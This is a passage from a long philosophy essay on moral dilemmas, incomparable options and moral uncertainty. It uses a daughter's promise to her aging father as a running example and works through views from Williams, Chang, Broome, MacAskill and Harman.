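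Lemmon kept agglomeration and denied that "ought" implies "can". There is some reason to deny this principle even apart from dilemmas. A man who gambles away the money he owes can no longer pay his debt, but it would be odd if losing the money meant that he no longer ought to pay it. Sinnott-Armstrong also rejects the principle, since he treats the link between "ought" and "can" as another conversational suggestion.

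Denying that a duty must be possible to fulfil creates a new problem for anyone who keeps agglomeration and carry-over, because the daughter then has a duty to do something impossible. In standard logic everything follows from an impossibility, so by carry-over she has a duty to do anything at all, including emptying her father's bank account. Nair calls this an explosion of obligations and considers it unacceptable, though perhaps not as bad as a contradiction.

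Dilemmas can therefore survive both arguments, but only if we give up principles we rely on elsewhere. If the only reason to give them up were that they rule out dilemmas, neither side would have persuaded the other. The cases of the debtor and the robbery victim provide some independent reason to give them up, so the logic doesn't settle the matter. But believing in dilemmas has consequences well beyond the tragic cases that make the belief attractive.

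### One or the other

Opponents still have to say what Sophie ought to do. They usually answer that she has a single disjunctive duty to save one child or the other, O(A ∨ B), rather than a separate duty to save each. She can fulfil this duty by saving either child, so on this view she may save either. Alan Donagan, a philosopher who argued that sound moral rules never leave an innocent person with only wrong options, gave the same answer for Sartre's student.

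In many cases this answer is obviously right. Someone who can afford one substantial donation and knows of several good charities doesn't fail morally by supporting only one of them. If a swimmer can reach only one of two drowning strangers, few people would say she does wrong by not saving the other.

Telling someone to pick either of two acts is easier to accept when both are good than when both are terrible, so this answer seems less adequate for Sophie. The swimmer does nothing to the stranger she can't reach, who would have drowned if she had never been there, but Sophie has to name the child whom the guard will kill. Philosophers describe this difference by distinguishing obligation dilemmas, in which more than one act is required, from prohibition dilemmas, in which every possible act is forbidden. The student's case, if it is a dilemma, is an obligation dilemma, and Sophie's is a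 prohibition dilemma.

Peter Vallentyne has argued that plausible principles of deontic logic may rule out obligation dilemmas without ruling out prohibition dilemmas. Sophie's case gives some support to this if we describe it as three prohibitions: she must not give up the first child, must not give up the second, and must not refuse and let both die. By carry-over, the first prohibition implies a duty to give up the second child or refuse, which doesn't contradict either of the other prohibitions on its own. A contradiction appears only when we combine them, which requires agglomeration. Someone who rejects agglomeration, as Williams did, can therefore accept deontic consistency and carry-over and still regard Sophie's situation as a dilemma.

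An opponent can reply that the guard is the one who does wrong, and that Sophie does the best anyone could by saving one child. It is hard to give her better advice, because both children die if she refuses to choose. People who find this reply inadequate usually agree that she should save one child, but they doubt that she would then have nothing to answer for.

### Absolute and non-negotiable requirements

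Rajczi (2002), in *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, argues that both sides have focused on the logic and neglected a question about what morality forbids. If duties differed only in weight, a person would have to fulfil the heavier one, or either one if they were equal. Dilemmas become a threat once some acts are forbidden whatever the consequences. Even then, most people apply absolute prohibitions only to things a person does, such as murder or torture, so someone facing two forbidden acts can avoid both by doing nothing. A dilemma is possible only if allowing something to happen can also be absolutely forbidden.

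Rajczi concludes that it remains an open question whether allowing harm can be absolutely forbidden. One reason for doubt is that Williams's Agamemnon would have to be forbidden to let great numbers of his soldiers come to harm, and a prohibition that depends on numbers seems to be one that can be weighed against other considerations. Rajczi replies that a prohibition on allowing anyone at all to die wouldn't depend on numbers. But almost everybody would be violating a prohibition that broad almost all the time. A narrower prohibition, on letting one's own child die, is more believable, and it would be enough to make all of Sophie's options wrong. But many people would say that a father must not murder someone to get food for his starving children, which suggests that they don't regard even this prohibition as absolute.

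The daughter is probably not in a dilemma by Rajczi's test, because hardly anyone thinks it is always wrong to break a promise about where someone will live or to leave an old man in some danger.

In *The Impossible Demands of Morality* (2017), an interview on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the American philosopher Lisa Tessman says that moral failure is sometimes inevitable because some moral requirements aren't "negotiable". A requirement is negotiable if some other good can make up for violating it, as saving a life makes up for a missed lunch. Violating a non-negotiable requirement imposes a loss that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit can make up for. If two non-negotiable requirements conflict, one may override the other in the decision about what to do, but the overridden one still applies and the person fails to meet it.

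This departs from the usual definition of a dilemma, which requires that neither duty override the other. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Tessman's *Moral Failure*, someone can fail morally even when a decision procedure has resolved the conflict. "What should I do?" can then have one correct answer even if every option involves doing wrong. Nussbaum similarly separates the question of what to do from the "tragic question" of whether any option is free from serious wrongdoing. On Tessman's view, an adviser could be right to tell the daughter to move her father, and she could still wrong him by doing it if no gain in safety could make up for what he loses by leaving home.

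Tessman's view requires her to deny that "ought" implies "can". Donagan avoids this by holding that moral rules are absolute but contain unstated conditions. On his view, the daughter's promise might always have meant "for as long as I can keep you safe here", and moving her father would break no rule.

Donagan did allow for dilemmas that people create by their own wrongdoing, for example by making two promises they know to be incompatible. The daughter's promise of "never" would be a case of this only if she knew, or was culpable for not knowing, that she couldn't keep it, and the Dutch relatives who made such promises soon after a diagnosis mostly hadn't foreseen what would come. Thomas Hill, a Kantian, thinks there is always a right way to act from now on, even for a person whose own wrongdoing created her situation.

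### Guilt, regret and amends

Williams, Marcus and Tessman also argue for dilemmas from moral residue, the guilt, regret or duty to make amends that can remain after a justified choice. McConnell has broken the argument down into four claims about the person who faces the conflict. Applied to the student, they are:

1. If he joins the Free French, he feels remorse or guilt about leaving his mother.
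2. It is appropriate for him to feel this.
3. If he had stayed, he would have felt remorse or guilt about not fighting.
4. That would have been equally appropriate.

The argument needs one more premise, that remorse and guilt are appropriate only in someone who has done wrong. If that premise is true, the student does wrong whichever option he chooses.

Carers' accounts support the psychological part of the argument. Matt Perrin felt guilty after moving his mother to assisted living, and Regina cried for a year. But the argument also requires that guilt was appropriate, and their feelings can't show that.

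McConnell replied that regret would be enough. Regret is appropriate whenever something good is lost or something bad happens, even if nobody could have prevented it. Remorse also involves believing that one has done wrong. So anyone who insists that the student should feel remorse, not just regret, has assumed that he does wrong either way, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Earl Conee made the same objection. Edmund Santurri gives an example of intense regret without guilt. An army medic without enough anaesthetic has to amputate a soldier's leg to save his life. She will deeply regret the pain she causes, but she has no reason to think she acted wrongly.

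The reply works if believing that one did wrong is the only thing that separates guilt from regret. Nair points out that there may be other ways to tell them apart. If so, a defender of dilemmas could show that the student feels guilt without first assuming that he did wrong. However, Fives (2024) argues that Williams's defence of dilemmas needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on an outweighed reason.

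Other critics accept that guilt or amends may be called for but deny that this proves wrongdoing. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a small promise in order to help a person in need should still make it up to the person he let down. Simon Blackburn describes a coach who correctly picks Agnes for the team over Belinda. The coach will probably still talk to Belinda, encourage her and suggest how she might improve, but owes nobody an apology.

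McConnell's own example is harder to dismiss. Bill is driving carefully, within the speed limit and with right of way, when a seven-year-old named Johnny sleds into the road in front of him and dies. Bill couldn't have seen him coming and did nothing wrong, but he feels something very like guilt. Most people would be disturbed if he said he had nothing to feel guilty about. We would also be disturbed if Sophie felt no guilt, and defenders of dilemmas take this as a sign that she did wrong. But Bill's case shows that we can have the same reaction when no one has done wrong.

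So the argument from residue doesn't prove that dilemmas exist, but it makes it hard to believe that someone who has chosen correctly has nothing further to feel or do about the option she rejected.

### Advising someone who may face a dilemma

McConnell argued against dilemmas from the fact that people ask for advice. The student went to Sartre to find out which of two things he ought to do. If he had been in a genuine dilemma and had recognised both duties, the complete answer would have been "you ought to do each of them", which he already knew. Yet his question seems reasonable. A believer in dilemmas can reply that nobody knows in advance whether a conflict is genuine, so it makes sense to check. McConnell responds that the believer must then treat every conflict as merely apparent and has no grounds for thinking that any is real.

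That goes too far, because someone can have good reason to think that Sophie's choice is a dilemma without having a test for every case. People also ask for advice for reasons that don't assume a single right act. The daughter may want to know which of two wrongs is less serious, or how to break her promise in the least hurtful way, and an adviser who believes in dilemmas could help her with both.

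If she does face a dilemma, or a conflict of the kind Tessman describes, the advice "Move him" is misleading on its own. Moving him may be the better option, but the advice implies that she will then have done everything she ought to do. An accurate adviser would add that her father will still have a legitimate complaint.

If there are no dilemmas, it would be false to tell an exhausted woman that she will wrong her father whatever she does, and it would burden her with guilt she doesn't deserve. An adviser would still have a reason to mention the promise. She may owe her father an explanation, and perhaps more visits or some of his own furniture in the new room, and she is more likely to offer these if she sees what he has lost. But she could do most of this after the move, so the duty to make amends is a stronger reason to make sure somebody raises the promise eventually than to raise it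 before she decides.

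## Options that cannot be ranked

The daughter may have no best option even if she faces no dilemma. Many critics of the single-verdict argument think options like hers can't be ranked as better, worse or equally good. They often call such options "incommensurable", but the philosopher Ruth Chang observes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) that writers have used that word for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". At least four claims need to be distinguished, because they differ on whether the daughter's question has a right answer.

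### Four claims about hard comparisons

The mildest claim is that the values lack a common unit, so nobody can say that keeping a promise is worth 1.4 times as much as a month of safety. Isaiah Berlin brought the word "incommensurable" into modern ethics with a 1958 lecture, suggesting that different kinds of liberty might clash as incommensurable values. His phrase can also be read as a stronger claim. Andersson and Herlitz report in *Value Incommensurability* (2022) that Bernard Williams distinguished four readings, ranging from the claim that no single currency measures all values to the claim that no conflict of values has a rational solution.

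A choice can have a right answer even when no common unit measures the options. Chang (2017) points out in *Hard Choices* that a lifetime's achievement clearly adds more to someone's well-being than a slice of apple pie, though no unit measures both. If the father were likely to die within a week at home, his daughter could know that moving him was better without knowing how much better.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made the stronger claim that some options are incomparable, meaning that no positive comparison holds between them. His example is a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Raz also thought that refusing to compare certain things is part of having certain relationships. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month, and Raz took this to show that a person who puts a price on companionship isn't capable of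 it. The daughter might be similarly indignant if someone offered her money to break her promise. But weighing the promise against her father's safety isn't insulting, so her choice is closer to the one between careers. If her options are incomparable, neither is the right one, and Raz would say that she has good reason to take either.

Chang thinks such options can be compared. On her view they are on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Her best-known example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for "equally creative" to sound right. Her argument uses a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, running from Michelangelo to someone hopeless. Mozart is plainly more creative than the hopeless sculptor, so the two are comparable. Chang holds that one small step along the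 line can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Critics such as Luke Elson suspect that this reasoning resembles the paradox of the heap, where removing one grain never seems to matter until the heap is gone. If the daughter's options are on a par, neither is better to begin with, though Chang thinks the daughter can change that.

John Broome thinks that only the three ordinary relations exist and that it is vague which of them holds. "Better" would then be vague in the way "bald" is. Some men are clearly bald, some clearly aren't, and for those in between, counting hairs wouldn't settle the question. On a common theory of vagueness, such a word has many acceptable precise meanings, and a sentence using it is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. Home might be better than the nursing home on some precise meanings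 of "better" and worse on others.

| Claim | Defender | Is there a right answer for the daughter? |
|---|---|---|
| The values have no common unit | Berlin | There can be, since ranking options doesn't require a unit |
| The options are incomparable | Raz | Neither option is better, and she may take either |
| The options are on a par | Chang | Neither is better at first, but she can give herself a reason that settles it |
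| It is vague which is better | Broome | There is an answer on each precise meaning of "better", but no definite one |

Chang's main objection to Broome is that people can settle a vague question by stipulation. If they agree to call a borderline man bald, nothing remains to argue about. But if the daughter decides to call the nursing home better, she still doesn't know whether it is. Defenders of vagueness have replied that she is uneasy only because so much is at stake. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, Chang answers with the example of a teacher comparing two very different finger paintings. Hardly anything depends on the result, yet declaring one more beautiful doesn't settle whether it is. This is a good reply, but stipulation doesn't settle every vague question either. If it is vague whether a man with dementia can still consent to a move, his doctor can't settle the question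 by deciding to call him competent.

Broome used to argue that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability or parity. His argument relied on what he called the collapsing principle, which says that if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y isn't definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better. Elson found a counterexample. He likes to holiday in large countries but doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland definitely isn't large and France is a borderline case, so Ireland is definitely not the better destination, while France may be. The principle then implies that France is definitely better, although it is vague whether France is large. Broome now accepts the counterexample. In *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, Rabinowicz also doubts that vagueness rules out incommensurability, and he offers a formal model in which both can occur.

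### The small-improvement argument

Raz, Chang and others support their views with an argument about slight improvements. Suppose that the daughter could install a stairlift and an alarm that calls a neighbour, which would make home care a little safer. The argument then runs:

1. Neither ordinary home care nor the nursing home is better than the other.
2. Safer home care is better than ordinary home care.
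3. Safer home care is not better than the nursing home.
4. If two options are equally good, anything better than one of them is also better than the other.
5. Therefore ordinary home care and the nursing home are not equally good.
6. Therefore neither is better, and they are not equally good.

The additive model shows how all the premises could be true together. Suppose the daughter can say only that the promise should carry between 0.30 and 0.45 of the total weight, and that one option is better only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. Home's score minus the nursing home's is 1.6*p* − 0.6, where *p* is the weight of the promise. The nursing home leads by 0.12 at a weight of 0.30 and home leads by 0.12 at 0.45, so neither is better.

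Let the stairlift and alarm raise the safety score at home from 0.3 to 0.4. If the father's safety and the daughter's health share the remaining weight equally, the totals are:

| Weight of the promise | Ordinary home care | Safer home care | Nursing home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.475 | 0.510 | 0.595 |
| 0.45 | 0.588 | 0.615 | 0.468 |

Safer home care beats ordinary home care across the whole range, but it doesn't beat the nursing home, because it loses when the promise has a weight of 0.30. This doesn't depend on the equal split. The improvement adds a tenth of whatever weight his safety has, which is at most 0.07 when the promise has 0.30, too little to close the gap of 0.12 there. If ordinary home care and the nursing home had been equally good, adding the stairlift and alarm would have made home care the better option.

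A larger improvement would settle the daughter's choice, even though her options are hard to rank. Hiring the night carer would put home ahead at every weight in the range.

The opening premise is the weakest. If the promise deserves a weight of 0.40 and the daughter hasn't worked that out, keeping her father at home is better, and the range describes only her ignorance. Chang replies with cases in which ignorance is implausible. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie, and neither tastes better to her. Adding whipped cream makes the pie taste better, but still not better than the sorbet. She is the authority on what tastes better to her, so there is no hidden fact for her to miss. *Hard Choices* also cites a 2016 study by Messerli and Reuter which suggests that people do make this pattern of judgements.

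The dessert example shows that ignorance can't explain every such case. It shows less about the daughter's case, because she has no similar authority over how much a promise matters. Broome's supporters can add that, on their view, the opening premise is neither definitely true nor definitely false. So the argument doesn't settle whether the explanation is ignorance, vagueness, parity or incomparability. It does make a tie hard to believe, because if her options were equally good, a stairlift and an alarm would be enough to make choosing the nursing home wrong.

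### Best options and maximal options

On the standard theory of rational choice, a person should choose an optimal option, one that is at least as good as every alternative. If the daughter's options can't be ranked, none of them is optimal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* contrasts this requirement with a weaker one proposed by the economist Amartya Sen. Under Sen's proposal, a person need only choose a maximal option, meaning that no alternative is better than it.

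With all three options available, ordinary home care isn't maximal, because safer home care is better. Safer home care and the nursing home are both maximal, but neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other. On Sen's rule, the daughter may choose either of them, but choosing ordinary home care would be a mistake. She can reach this conclusion without a complete ranking.

This gives the single-verdict view a correct answer that doesn't depend on a tie, so she is still free to choose when one option gets slightly better.

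Of the four accounts, Broome's appeal to vagueness adds the least to the ordinary idea of "better" but causes the most trouble for the view that there is always one correct verdict. If "better" is given a precise meaning on which the promise has a weight of 0.30, the daughter ought to move her father, but if the weight is 0.45, she ought to keep him at home. "You may do either" is true only at the exact weight where the two scores are equal. Broome concludes that in such cases each choice may be only borderline permissible, so an adviser who told her that either would be fine would be claiming too much.

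Chang thinks Sen's rule is too permissive for another reason. One option may be "not worse" than another because someone has compared them and found neither better, or because no comparison is possible. She thinks a rational choice requires a comparison. Raz thinks it is enough to have good reasons for an option and no stronger reasons against it. His answer is more convincing in the case of the daughter. She could explain to anyone why she moved her father, or why she kept him at home, and acting on either explanation does not seem irrational.

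Some people would break the deadlock with a further criterion, but this can go wrong. Suppose the daughter decides that when neither option is better, she will take the one she can arrange sooner. Ordinary home care is already in place, the nursing home has a room next week, and the building work for safer home care would take a month. With all three available, she rules out ordinary home care because it is worse than safer home care, then chooses the nursing home over safer home care because it is sooner. If the builder cancels, only ordinary home care and the nursing home are left, and she chooses ordinary home care because it is sooner. She has reversed her decision because she lost an option she wasn't going to take. Herlitz has shown that two-step methods like this are prone to such reversals unless they meet extra formal conditions.

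### Committing to an option

Sen's rule leaves the daughter with two permissible options and no reason to prefer one. Chang thinks the daughter can create such a reason. Most reasons are what Chang calls given reasons, which come from facts outside a person's will, such as the danger on the stairs. When the given reasons leave two options on a par, the person can commit to some feature of one option, which makes that feature a new, will-based reason for choosing it.

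The daughter might commit herself to being the one who looks after her father. That would give her a further reason to keep him at home, and keeping him there might become what she has most reason to do. Another woman in the same position might commit herself to her father's safety and be just as right to move him. But no commitment could make it right to leave him alone in the house without help, because the given reasons rule that out.

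Unlike a promise, a commitment of this kind doesn't need anyone else to accept it, and the person who makes it can withdraw it later. A person can also drift instead of committing, which means choosing an option because it is the easiest or because her relatives expect it. Chang considers drifting rational too, though she says many law students are drifters.

An obvious objection is that committing is just what Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called "picking", an arbitrary selection between options when the reasons don't favour either, as when a shopper takes one of two identical tins. Because the options are on a par, the daughter has no more reason, before she commits herself, to commit to her father's care than to his safety. So she seems to pick a commitment arbitrarily and then treat it as a reason.

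Chang can reply that a commitment affects what the person has reason to do later. A shopper who picked the left-hand tin has no reason to pick the left-hand one next week, whereas the daughter who commits herself to her father's care has a reason to turn down the next room that becomes free. This difference is real, but it doesn't answer the objection, which was about what the commitment rests on. Ordinary facts also explain much of the difference. By next month her father will be relying on her, and she may have cut her hours at work. These are given reasons, and she would have them even if she had decided by tossing a coin.

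In another chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, Elson doubts one of Chang's arguments for will-based reasons. People go on deliberating after they have concluded that neither option is better, and this doesn't seem irrational. Chang suggests that it makes sense because deliberating can create reasons as well as discover them. Elson replies that people also sensibly go on deliberating when they already think one option is best. He kept comparing travel insurance after he had found what looked like the best policy, because he wanted to be sure he hadn't missed a cheaper one. The daughter could have a similar motive for lying awake over a decision she has already thought through.

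The objections cast serious doubt on whether an act of will can create a reason, but less on Chang's claim that people often resolve such choices by deciding what they will stand for.

### The money pump

Sen's rule is easier to exploit when choices come one after another. Suppose the father already has safer home care.

1. A room in the nursing home becomes free. Neither option is better, so his daughter may accept, and she does.
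2. A month later she can bring him back, but she has returned the stairlift and alarm, so he would have only ordinary home care. Again neither option is better, and she brings him back.
3. The company offers to reinstall the equipment for a fee. Safer home care is better than ordinary home care, so she pays.

She has paid to end up where she started, and her father has moved twice. Philosophers call this a money pump because someone could repeat it until she had nothing left. This couldn't happen if her ranking were complete and consistent. If the nursing home is at least as good as safer home care, and ordinary home care is at least as good as the nursing home, then ordinary home care must be at least as good as the safer kind, which is false. Some conclude that a rational person's ranking must be complete.

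Andersson and Herlitz call this a weak kind of money pump. A person who preferred each new option to the last would want to make every swap, but the daughter is only permitted to make them and can refuse at any stage.

Philosophers have suggested several ways she could avoid being exploited without completing her ranking. Edward McClennen thought a rational person can be resolute, making a plan and sticking to it, although critics ask why revising a plan should be irrational. Rabinowicz has discussed a person who looks ahead by working backwards from the final choice. She would see where the first swap could lead and might turn it down, but this can mean giving up an option she was otherwise free to take. Nien-hê Hsieh argues that the reasons for choosing something like a career also count against constantly switching, since a career goes well only if one stays with it. Similarly, a man with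 a failing memory will gain little from a nursing home if he leaves before he knows the staff.

Broome argues that vagueness explains what went wrong. Moving the father to the nursing home was acceptable only if the promise weighs at most about 0.355, assuming the equal split used in the table. Bringing him back to ordinary home care was acceptable only if it weighs at least 0.375. No weight meets both conditions, so at least one of the swaps was wrong on every precise meaning of "better", though it may be vague which. Broome sees this as a point in favour of his view, because both swaps might have been permissible if the options were incomparable or on a par.

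Chang counts the same result against him. She thinks people must be free to change direction, even when they end up with something worse than they could have had, and that they have this freedom in hard choices. That is plausible for a woman who gives up banking for interior design and later returns to a slightly worse job in banking, but much less plausible for the daughter, because her old father would bear the consequences of her changes of mind. In her case, Broome's judgement that something went wrong is better.

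Neither judgement requires a complete ranking. The daughter can avoid the loss by considering the moves together and remembering what she has already turned down. She could also avoid it by fixing the promise's weight at 0.40, but she would have no reason to choose 0.40 over 0.35, which would reverse the verdict on ordinary home care.

### What is left for an adviser

An adviser can still help with much of this. He can point out that safer home care is better than ordinary home care, ask whether a night carer is available, and question her about the promise until the range narrows, perhaps enough to settle the matter.

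Doctors and patients can divide a decision in a similar way. Herlitz considers two treatments, one of which adds more years of life while the other makes those years healthier, and supposes that neither is better for the patient's health overall. The doctor can rule out every worse treatment on medical grounds, and the patient then chooses between the two that remain.

Any further help an adviser could give depends on why the options are hard to rank. If the only problem is that the daughter doesn't know how much the promise matters, a wiser adviser might know and could tell her what to do. If the options are incomparable, she could ask the adviser to pick for her, and his pick would be no worse than her own.

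If Chang is right, he could pick an option for her, but only her own commitment could make it the one she has most reason to choose. If he says "Move him", he may be telling her what he would stand for in her place, but she would have no verdict until she decided what she herself stands for.

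## Reaching a verdict when unsure which moral view is right

The daughter may have no wiser adviser to tell her how much her promise matters, and she can't wait for philosophers to agree. She then has to decide without knowing which moral view is correct, which philosophers call moral uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows what the money would do, but not how much she owes to distant strangers.

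Moral uncertainty differs from factual uncertainty. If the daughter doesn't know how likely her father is to fall, a doctor could help her, but she can't learn from medical records whether a promise still binds her when keeping it harms them both. Moral uncertainty also differs from parity, because one of her options may well be better even though she can't tell which.

Several philosophers think a person who is unsure which moral view is right can still reach a verdict, as long as she can say how confident she is in each view. They disagree about how she should use those levels of confidence to decide.

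### Three rules

Suppose her credence, or degree of confidence, is 0.4 in a promise-based view and 0.6 in a welfare view. Home care scores 10 and the nursing home 0 on the promise-based view, while home care scores 0 and the nursing home 5 on the welfare view. The scores represent what MacAskill and colleagues call choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing an option.

The simplest rule is to follow the view one thinks is most likely to be right. Under this rule, she would move her father, because she finds the welfare view more likely.

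MacAskill and colleagues defend maximising expected choiceworthiness. A person unsure which moral view is right scores how choiceworthy each option is under each view, then multiplies each score by her credence in that view. She adds the results for each option and chooses the one with the highest total.

| | Promise-based view (0.4) | Welfare view (0.6) | Expected score | Expected score if the welfare scale doubles |
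|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home care | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Nursing home | 0 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Home care wins by 4 to 3, even though she thinks she probably ought to move him. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, rejects this way of deciding but explains its appeal using the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who doesn't expect a fire still has reason to insure against one, because a fire would cost far more than the premium.

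Under a third rule, the daughter imagines a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. Bostrom (2009) introduced the idea as a metaphor that he didn't think was exactly right, and Newberry and Ord (2021) develop it in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In their version, delegates bargain before voting and believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes actually wins. The false belief gives a majority a reason to bargain with a minority it could outvote.

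With 40 promise delegates, 60 welfare delegates and only two options, there is nothing to bargain over, and the nursing home wins. Suppose a supported flat near the daughter becomes available, with staff on call. Her father would have to leave his house, but not for a nursing home. The flat scores 8 on the promise-based view and 4 on the welfare view. Without a deal, the promise delegates have an expected score of 4 (a 0.4 chance of 10) and the welfare delegates 3 (a 0.6 chance of 5), so all 100 do better by voting for the flat. It also has the highest expected choiceworthiness, at 5.6. Only someone following the most likely view would still choose the nursing home.

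### The trouble with following the most likely view

That last result is a good reason to reject the most-likely-view rule. MacAskill and colleagues make the same point with the example of Susan, a doctor with one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. Giving the woman all of it produces 50 units of welfare, giving the chimpanzee all of it produces 100, and splitting it produces 49 for each. Susan is equally confident that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. The expected values of the three options are therefore 50, 50 and 73.5, so she should split the drug. She knows that splitting it is slightly wrong on either view, but either alternative risks a much more serious wrong.

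The rule's verdict also depends on how one counts views. The daughter may realise that her welfare view covers two theories, one on which only happiness matters and one on which friendship also matters in itself. Both favour the nursing home, and she gives each a credence of 0.3. The promise-based view, at 0.4, is now her most likely view, so the verdict switches to home care, although she is as confident as before that she ought to move him. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, would count two theories as one only if she is certain they will never disagree about what to do. MacAskill and colleagues reply that almost any two theories disagree somewhere, so under this test a person could have to follow a theory she gives a credence of only 2%, even when all the others oppose it.

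She could avoid the counting problem by choosing the option most likely to be permissible, which would be the nursing home however finely she divides the welfare view. But this rule still doesn't account for how much is at stake on each view, and under it, Susan should not split the drug.

### Comparing scores across theories

The table's last column shows the main difficulty with expected choiceworthiness. Doubling the welfare scores reverses the verdict, and the welfare view gives her no basis for deciding whether to double them. An advocate of that view can say that one improvement in the father's life matters twice as much as another, but can't deduce from this how a lost unit of welfare compares with a broken promise on a rival theory. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, consider this lack of a common scale perhaps the most important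 difference between moral and factual uncertainty. Gamblers don't know whether they will win, but they can measure every outcome in dollars.

MacAskill and colleagues think we can often meaningfully compare how much is at stake under different moral views. They describe Rebecca, who is unsure whether a good life consists of pleasure or of self-realisation. She can have all of one and almost none of the other, or very nearly the maximum of both. It seems obvious that she should choose the balanced life, so rough comparisons are sometimes enough. Given how likely the daughter thinks each view is, she needs to know only whether more than one and a half times as much is at stake in this choice under the promise-based view as under the welfare view. She may be unable to tell even that. But if the supported flat is available, she hardly needs a common scale, because the flat beats both alternatives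 whether the welfare scale is left unchanged, doubled or quintupled.

Another reply is to put the theories on an equal footing by rescaling their scores, for example so that each view's best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. With only home care and the nursing home available, this doubles the welfare scores, and the nursing home wins by 0.6 to 0.4. But when two views rank two options in opposite orders, the option favored by the more likely view always wins under this rescaling, regardless of the stakes.

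Adding an option that she would never take can change her decision. Suppose she could also leave her father alone in his house without help, which scores 5 on the promise-based view and −20 on the welfare view. After rescaling, the nursing home still scores 1 on the welfare view, but home care now scores 0.8 because it is so much better than leaving him alone. Home care now wins by 0.88 to 0.6. MacAskill, Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt have argued for equalising the variance of the scores, a measure of their spread, instead. Newberry and Ord report that rescaling methods can conflict with standard principles of rational choice.

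Bargaining can avoid the problem. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) replace voting with a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people. Its simplest form selects the option with the largest product of each side's gains over what it would get without a deal. Doubling one side's scores doubles every product, so it can't change which option wins. But someone still has to decide what each side gets without a deal, and that choice can affect the outcome.

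Kaczmarek and colleagues also favour bargaining. They start from the intuition that someone torn between two charities should split her donation in proportion to her credences, but they admit that splitting makes no sense for many other choices. In their example of a flooding mine with animals trapped in two shafts, partly blocking both shafts kills all the animals. The daughter could split her father's week into three days at home and four in the nursing home, but this would break her promise and might unsettle him more than a permanent move.

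### Domination by extreme views

Maximising expected choiceworthiness can also let an unlikely view determine the decision if the stakes on that view are high enough. On the doubled welfare scale, the nursing home leads by 6 to 4. Suppose the daughter moves one percentage point of credence from the welfare view to the view that breaking a promise to a parent is as bad as murder. If home care scores 1,000 on this view and the nursing home 0, home care now wins by 14 to 5.9, even though she is 99% sure that the view is false.

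In the parliament, this view would have one delegate out of 100, who couldn't gain more votes by caring more. However, the parliament has its own problems. Suppose three views are equally likely and rank the options as follows:

- nursing home, flat, home care
- flat, home care, nursing home
- home care, nursing home, flat

Two thirds of the delegates prefer the nursing home to the flat, two thirds prefer the flat to home care, and two thirds prefer home care to the nursing home, so the daughter could go round in a circle if she made a series of two-way choices. Newberry and Ord accept that this is a serious defect, but they cite a result by Nick Beckstead about factual uncertainty that suggests it is hard to avoid. Any method must give extreme possibilities too much influence, give them too little, or allow such circles.

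### Whether moral uncertainty changes what one ought to do

Weatherson and Harman think we don't need any of these rules. In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) compares two women. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and has an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains syrup but might contain arsenic. Martha has studied the arguments about eating meat and concluded that it is permissible, though she isn't certain. Carla shouldn't use the bottle, but Weatherson thinks Martha does nothing wrong by ordering steak if her conclusion is correct.

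Weatherson also objects to the motive behind hedging. He argues that a good person cares about the people and animals her actions affect, while someone who gives up steak only in case eating it is wrong cares about her own moral record. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a decent person cares about both. The daughter should care about her father and about her word, but she would be missing something if she didn't also care whether she was treating him wrongly. Weatherson accepts that a person may avoid an act because it might be cowardly, and the daughter's fear that moving her father would be disloyal seems to be the same kind of worry.

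Harman's main argument concerns blame:

1. If a person's moral credences determine what she ought to do, then someone who is certain of a false moral view ought to act on it, and she isn't to blame for doing so.
2. People who act wrongly out of certainty in a false moral view can be to blame.
3. Therefore moral credences don't determine what a person ought to do.

Harman gives the example of Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After hearing some conservative speeches, he has a 10% credence that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. If that wrong would be more than nine times as bad as breaking his promise, maximising expected choiceworthiness means refusing to teach her. Harman thinks that he should teach her anyway, and that Sue would be right to resent him if he refused. On her view, what Bob should do usually depends on his beliefs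 about the non-moral facts and on which moral view is true, not on his moral doubts.

MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone is no excuse, but they think a person who has honestly done her best to find out what is right doesn't deserve blame. Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies to Harman by appealing to the credences a person's evidence supports, which may differ from the ones she has. This answers Bob's case well, because a few speeches hardly justify his 10% credence. The daughter's case is different, because serious people defend both of the views she is considering.

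On Harman's view, the daughter ought to move her father if the welfare view is true and keep him at home if the promise-based view is true. That could be correct, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know which view is true. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the cause of a person's uncertainty shouldn't matter so much. Someone may wonder whether chickens are persons without knowing whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or what makes something a person. It would be bizarre if she had to find out which before deciding what to eat. Likewise, the daughter may not know whether her doubts are about how her father would take the move or what she owes him.

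### Whose credences count

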